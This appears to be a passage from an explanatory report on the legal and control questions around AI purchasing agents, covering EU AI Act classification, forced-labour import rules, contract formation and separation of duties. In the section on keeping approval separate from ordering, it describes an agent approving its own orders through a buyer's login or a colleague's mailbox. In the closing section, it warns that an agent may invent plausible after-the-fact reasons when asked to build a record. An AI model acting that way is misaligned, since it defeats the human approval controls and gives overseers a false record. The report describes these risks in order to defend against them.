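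**Managing workers** is the other way an agent can qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, traits or characteristics, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. After a port strike, for example, an agent might move a delivery to Saturday and assign a driver. Annex III probably covers the agent if it picks the driver with the fastest past deliveries, but probably not if it picks whoever is already on the rota.

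The same category could also cover AI used to check the human reviewers. A company that uses AI to score how carefully each buyer reviews proposals is monitoring and evaluating workers, even if the AI purchasing agent the buyer supervises isn't high-risk. The pump maker can avoid this by having colleagues, rather than AI, mark the planted-error tests.

Splitting the work between several agents may not avoid the Act's high-risk rules. According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines assess complex and agentic systems as a whole where their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so the rerouting agent and the agent that selects the driver could count as one system. Legal 500 points out that having a person make the final decision isn't a reliable way to avoid the rules either. Human involvement can help show that a system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work,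 which the Act may exempt, but a high-risk system must have human oversight and isn't exempt because of it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), dated May, could change, and Legal 500 still refers to them as a draft. The pump maker should write a page on what its agent is for, why no entry in Annex III fits, and which new task would make one fit. If a system matches an entry and its provider relies on an exemption, the Act requires the provider to document its assessment that the exemption applies.

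### When the high-risk duties begin

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Systems | Duties apply from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | An agent that assigns drivers by their past performance |
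| Safety components and products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | An AI safety component of a regulated product that needs outside assessment |

Machinery, including pumps, now falls under separate rules. The European Commission must write equivalent AI requirements under the EU's machinery regulation, and these must also apply by 2 August 2028. They could affect the pump maker if it sold a pump with an AI safety cut-off, but they would not apply to the agent that orders the pump's seals.

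Legislators delayed the duties partly because the official technical standards were late. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing reports that one standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development.

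Systems already on the market get further relief. If a provider lawfully sold the first unit of a given model before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) This exemption is more useful for a sensor that stays the same for ten years than for an agent whose vendor replaces the language model every few months. The law doesn't specify whether such a replacement counts as significant. When a company buys an agent for one of the listed uses, its contract with the vendor should state who will decide that and who will pay for the compliance work.

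### How trade laws turn a supplier map into evidence

For the pump maker, laws on where goods come from are likely to matter more than the AI Act. Under those laws, a customs officer may ask the company for proof of what its supply chain map shows.

The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) sets the strictest burden of proof. It presumes that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by companies on an official list, involve forced labour, and bars them from the United States. The presumption applies even when the Xinjiang input is many steps back in the supply chain. For example, if a seal contains a ring made with silicon carbide powder from Xinjiang, the presumption applies to the seal.

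To get an exception, according to Akin Gump's *New UFLPA Compliance Guidance*, an importer must have followed the government's guidance in full, answered every question from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) completely, and provided "clear and convincing evidence" that the goods were made without forced labour. King & Spalding's *CBP Issues Operational Guidance for Importers* adds that the evidence must concern the specific shipment. An importer can also argue that the law doesn't apply because no part of the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company, but it needs documents for that too.

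The guidance doesn't define "clear and convincing". CBP officials have described it as a higher standard than a "preponderance of the evidence", according to JD Supra's *Complying with the Uyghur Forced Labor*. A preponderance means that something is more likely true than not. An agent's 94% confidence in a supply link therefore doesn't necessarily meet the higher standard, even though it is well above half.

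The map's confidence score wouldn't show CBP where the powder in this shipment came from, because it only estimates whether the ring maker buys from a certain powder plant. In an invented example, the ring maker used 1,000 kg of powder last quarter but has invoices for only 700 kg, from a plant outside Xinjiang. The map could correctly link the two companies with 100% confidence, but the other 300 kg would still be unexplained and could be in any of the rings. To trace it, the importer needs the missing invoices, plus production and transport records that connect particular batches of powder to particular rings and seals. A search that found no supplier in Xinjiang wouldn't account for the 300 kg either, because the map may be missing that link.

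Under CBP's 2022 guidance, importers have 30 days after a detention to supply the evidence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Importers get operational guidance on China forced labor import ban*. Suppliers answer questions about their own sources slowly or not at all, so the pump maker should collect the documents before the goods leave. It should also check the current guidance and list of companies each time its agent proposes a new source.

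Three EU laws require different evidence from companies. The table describes each law as originally adopted. The EU has since amended the due-diligence directive, and dates, thresholds and product lists can change, so companies should take those details from the current texts.

| Law | What a company has to show | What an agent's score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Labour Regulation (2024) | Answers to an authority's questions about who made the product and what the company did to prevent forced labour | Names, documents and any action taken |
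| Deforestation Regulation (2023) | For listed products made from cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soya or wood, the coordinates of the land, and evidence that production was legal and involved no deforestation after 2020 | The plots of land |
| Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024) | How a large company identified, ranked and dealt with harm to people and the environment in its supply chain | The harm itself |

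The Forced Labour Regulation bans goods made with forced labour from the EU market. The authority has to establish that forced labour took place, whereas the UFLPA requires the importer to rebut a presumption that it did. A company that doesn't respond still takes a risk, because the authority can decide on the evidence it has.

The Deforestation Regulation may apply to the pump maker even though it buys no timber or coffee. The original list of products included articles made from natural rubber, so an importer of rubber gaskets should check the material and the customs code. A link from the gasket maker to a rubber trader isn't enough, because a trader may mix rubber from hundreds of farms.

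The due-diligence directive covers harm to people, but the risk score that AlMahri and colleagues use measures threats to deliveries. A mine that relies on forced labour but always delivers on time would get a low risk score. A company that wants its agent to help with due diligence needs a second score based on how severe and likely the harm to people is, with evidence from workers, unions or inspectors.

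The directive also fits badly with a rule that replaces any supplier above a threshold. As adopted, it treated ending a business relationship as a last resort, after attempts to fix the problem, because leaving can make things worse for the workers. The pump maker is probably too small for the directive to apply to it directly, but its largest customers may be covered, and they are likely to pass their questions on to it. If the pump maker signs a form that contains an agent's guess, the guess becomes the company's own statement.

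### Who is bound when an agent places an order

A company usually can't escape an order by arguing that no person read it. In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model statute that binds only in states that enact it. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. Two such agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or what terms they agreed to. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Both laws predate language models, but a program that a company set up to buy seals fits the definition.

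The UETA's rule for mistakes gives more protection when a person makes the error than when a program does. A buyer who types 6,000 instead of 600 into a supplier's automated order form can avoid the order if the form gave her no chance to correct the error, she reports it promptly, and she meets a few other conditions. If her company's agent makes the same mistake, that rule doesn't apply, and the company has to rely on the general law of mistake.

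The UETA also allows two firms to agree on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one firm follows it, and the other would have caught the error by doing the same, the firm that followed it can avoid the mistaken order. For example, the pump maker and the seal maker could agree that both will confirm any order above 300 seals by phone. If only the seal maker skipped this step, it would have trouble enforcing a mistaken order for 6,000.

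The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), prepared by the United Nations' trade law commission, starts from the same principle and also has no force until a country enacts it. Between the parties, an automated system's action counts as the action of whichever party their agreement specifies or, without an agreement, of the party that uses the system for that purpose. However, the other side can't rely on an action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

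That exception might release the pump maker from an order for 6,000 seals, nearly seven months' supply, if the seal maker knew the pump maker's usual volume. It wouldn't help with the 900 seals that the agent and the buyer ordered because of a false report of a fire. Such an order is plausible during a shortage, and the seal maker had no reason to suspect a mistake.

The pump maker can then try to recover its loss from the agent's vendor under their separate contract. In an invented example, that contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of $60,000 and excludes lost profit. If the agent recommends an unsuitable supplier and the company loses $2 million, it can recover at most 3% of that. If a wrong order leaves 300 pumps unbuilt at $200 profit each, the $60,000 loss is within the limit, but the company may recover nothing because all of it is lost profit.

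A vendor may reasonably refuse unlimited liability for software that acts on a customer's own map and rules. The pump maker can instead ask for a higher liability limit in narrower cases, such as orders that break a rule in its authority table or orders the agent sends after the pump maker suspends it. The contract should also guarantee access to the agent's log, which can help settle disputes over whether the vendor's agent or the pump maker's data caused such an order.

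### Keeping approval separate from ordering

Long before AI agents existed, companies learned not to let one person choose a supplier, place the order, confirm the delivery and release the payment. Someone who can do all four can invent a supplier and pay it. Dividing these tasks also catches honest mistakes, because a warehouse worker who counts 300 seals doesn't know that the order was for 600 and won't adjust the count to match.

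A 1977 US law requires companies that report to the federal securities regulator to keep accurate books and to maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". An authority table fits that wording well. The rule that lets the agent reorder bolts is a general authorization, and the head of purchasing's approval of a new seal maker is a specific one. The law doesn't specify how to divide the work, and a private firm may not have to follow it, but an auditor or a bank will probably ask the pump maker about the same records and controls.

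An agent can undo the separation between ordering and approving without anyone intending it. Suppose a buyer lets the agent use her login to fill in order forms, and the login also lets her approve orders of up to $15,000. The agent can then place an order and approve it, and the purchasing system will record both actions as the buyer's. If the agent can also open a colleague's mailbox, the approval may be recorded as the colleague's instead. The company needs to give the agent its own account, which can draft and send orders but never approve them, and to require approvers to confirm in a way the agent can't use, such as a code on their own phones. A second agent can't replace the human approver, because nobody can hold it responsible and it may miss the same problems as the first, as in Project Vend.

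The controls should also cover the people who run the agent. An engineer who can raise the order limit from 300 seals to 3,000 has more spending power than the buyer, even though her name isn't on any order. The head of purchasing should approve changes to limits, supplier lists and bank details, and the system should record the old and new values. A firm with only two buyers may be unable to separate these duties fully. Its owner can instead review a list of the month's new suppliers and changed bank details, which takes a few minutes and covers the costliest kinds of fraud.

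### A specimen record

This record covers one supplier change at the pump maker, with invented details. A quarry strike has reduced what the current seal maker can deliver, and the agent proposes replacing that supplier. The head of purchasing decides instead to split the order between the current seal maker and a second one. The agent isn't high-risk, and the pump maker imports the second maker's seals into the United States.

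| Item | What the record contains | Legal duty or good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The report of the strike as the agent read it, the stock level and all open orders | Good practice |
| Versions | The language model, the agent's instructions, the score's code, and the map dated 2 March | Good practice |
| Sources | The customs record that links the sand processor to the quarry, and the current seal maker's written statement that it can deliver 500 seals | Good practice |
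| Origin of the goods | Invoices, production records and transport papers for the powder, rings and seals in this shipment | Legal burden on the importer if CBP detains the seals under the UFLPA; collecting them in advance is good practice |
| Calculation | The five inputs and the score of 0.67; cost of replacement $91,200, cost of splitting $40,800 | Good practice |
| Proposal | Replace the current seal maker | Good practice |
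| Approver | The head of purchasing's name, her authority to decide, and her own view before she saw the proposal | Good practice; if US securities law applies, it also helps prove a control that is a legal duty |
| Changes | "Replace" became "split", because the current maker can still deliver 500 seals | Good practice |
| Order | 400 seals at $52, or $20,800, with the exact terms and the supplier's acceptance | Legal duty to keep under ordinary business and tax rules, which vary by country |
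| Time | Proposal at 9:10, page opened at 11:25, approval at 11:50, order sent at 11:51 | Good practice, apart from the dates on the order |
| Outcome | 394 seals passed inspection and six leaked; the current maker delivered its 500 on time | Good practice, apart from delivery and payment records |

If the agent were high-risk, Articles 12 and 26 would legally require the relevant automatic logs once the postponed date arrived. The logs would probably cover much of the inputs, calculation and time, but not the head of purchasing's reasons or how the seals performed. Those entries are still worth keeping, because the line on changes shows that she did more than click a button, and the outcome is the only evidence of whether her change was a good one.

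The purchasing system should record each event as it happens, in a log that neither the agent nor the approver can edit. If the company asks an agent to assemble the record a year later, the agent may supply a plausible reason for a decision that nobody explained at the time. Corrections should appear as new entries, with a name and date, next to the ones they correct.

The six-month minimum for keeping high-risk logs is too short for a supplier change. A seal can fail after a year in service, and a tax inspector may ask about the order even later. The simplest rule is to keep the whole record for as long as the law requires the company to keep the order, and to remove personal details, such as how many minutes the head of purchasing spent on the page, once nobody needs them.
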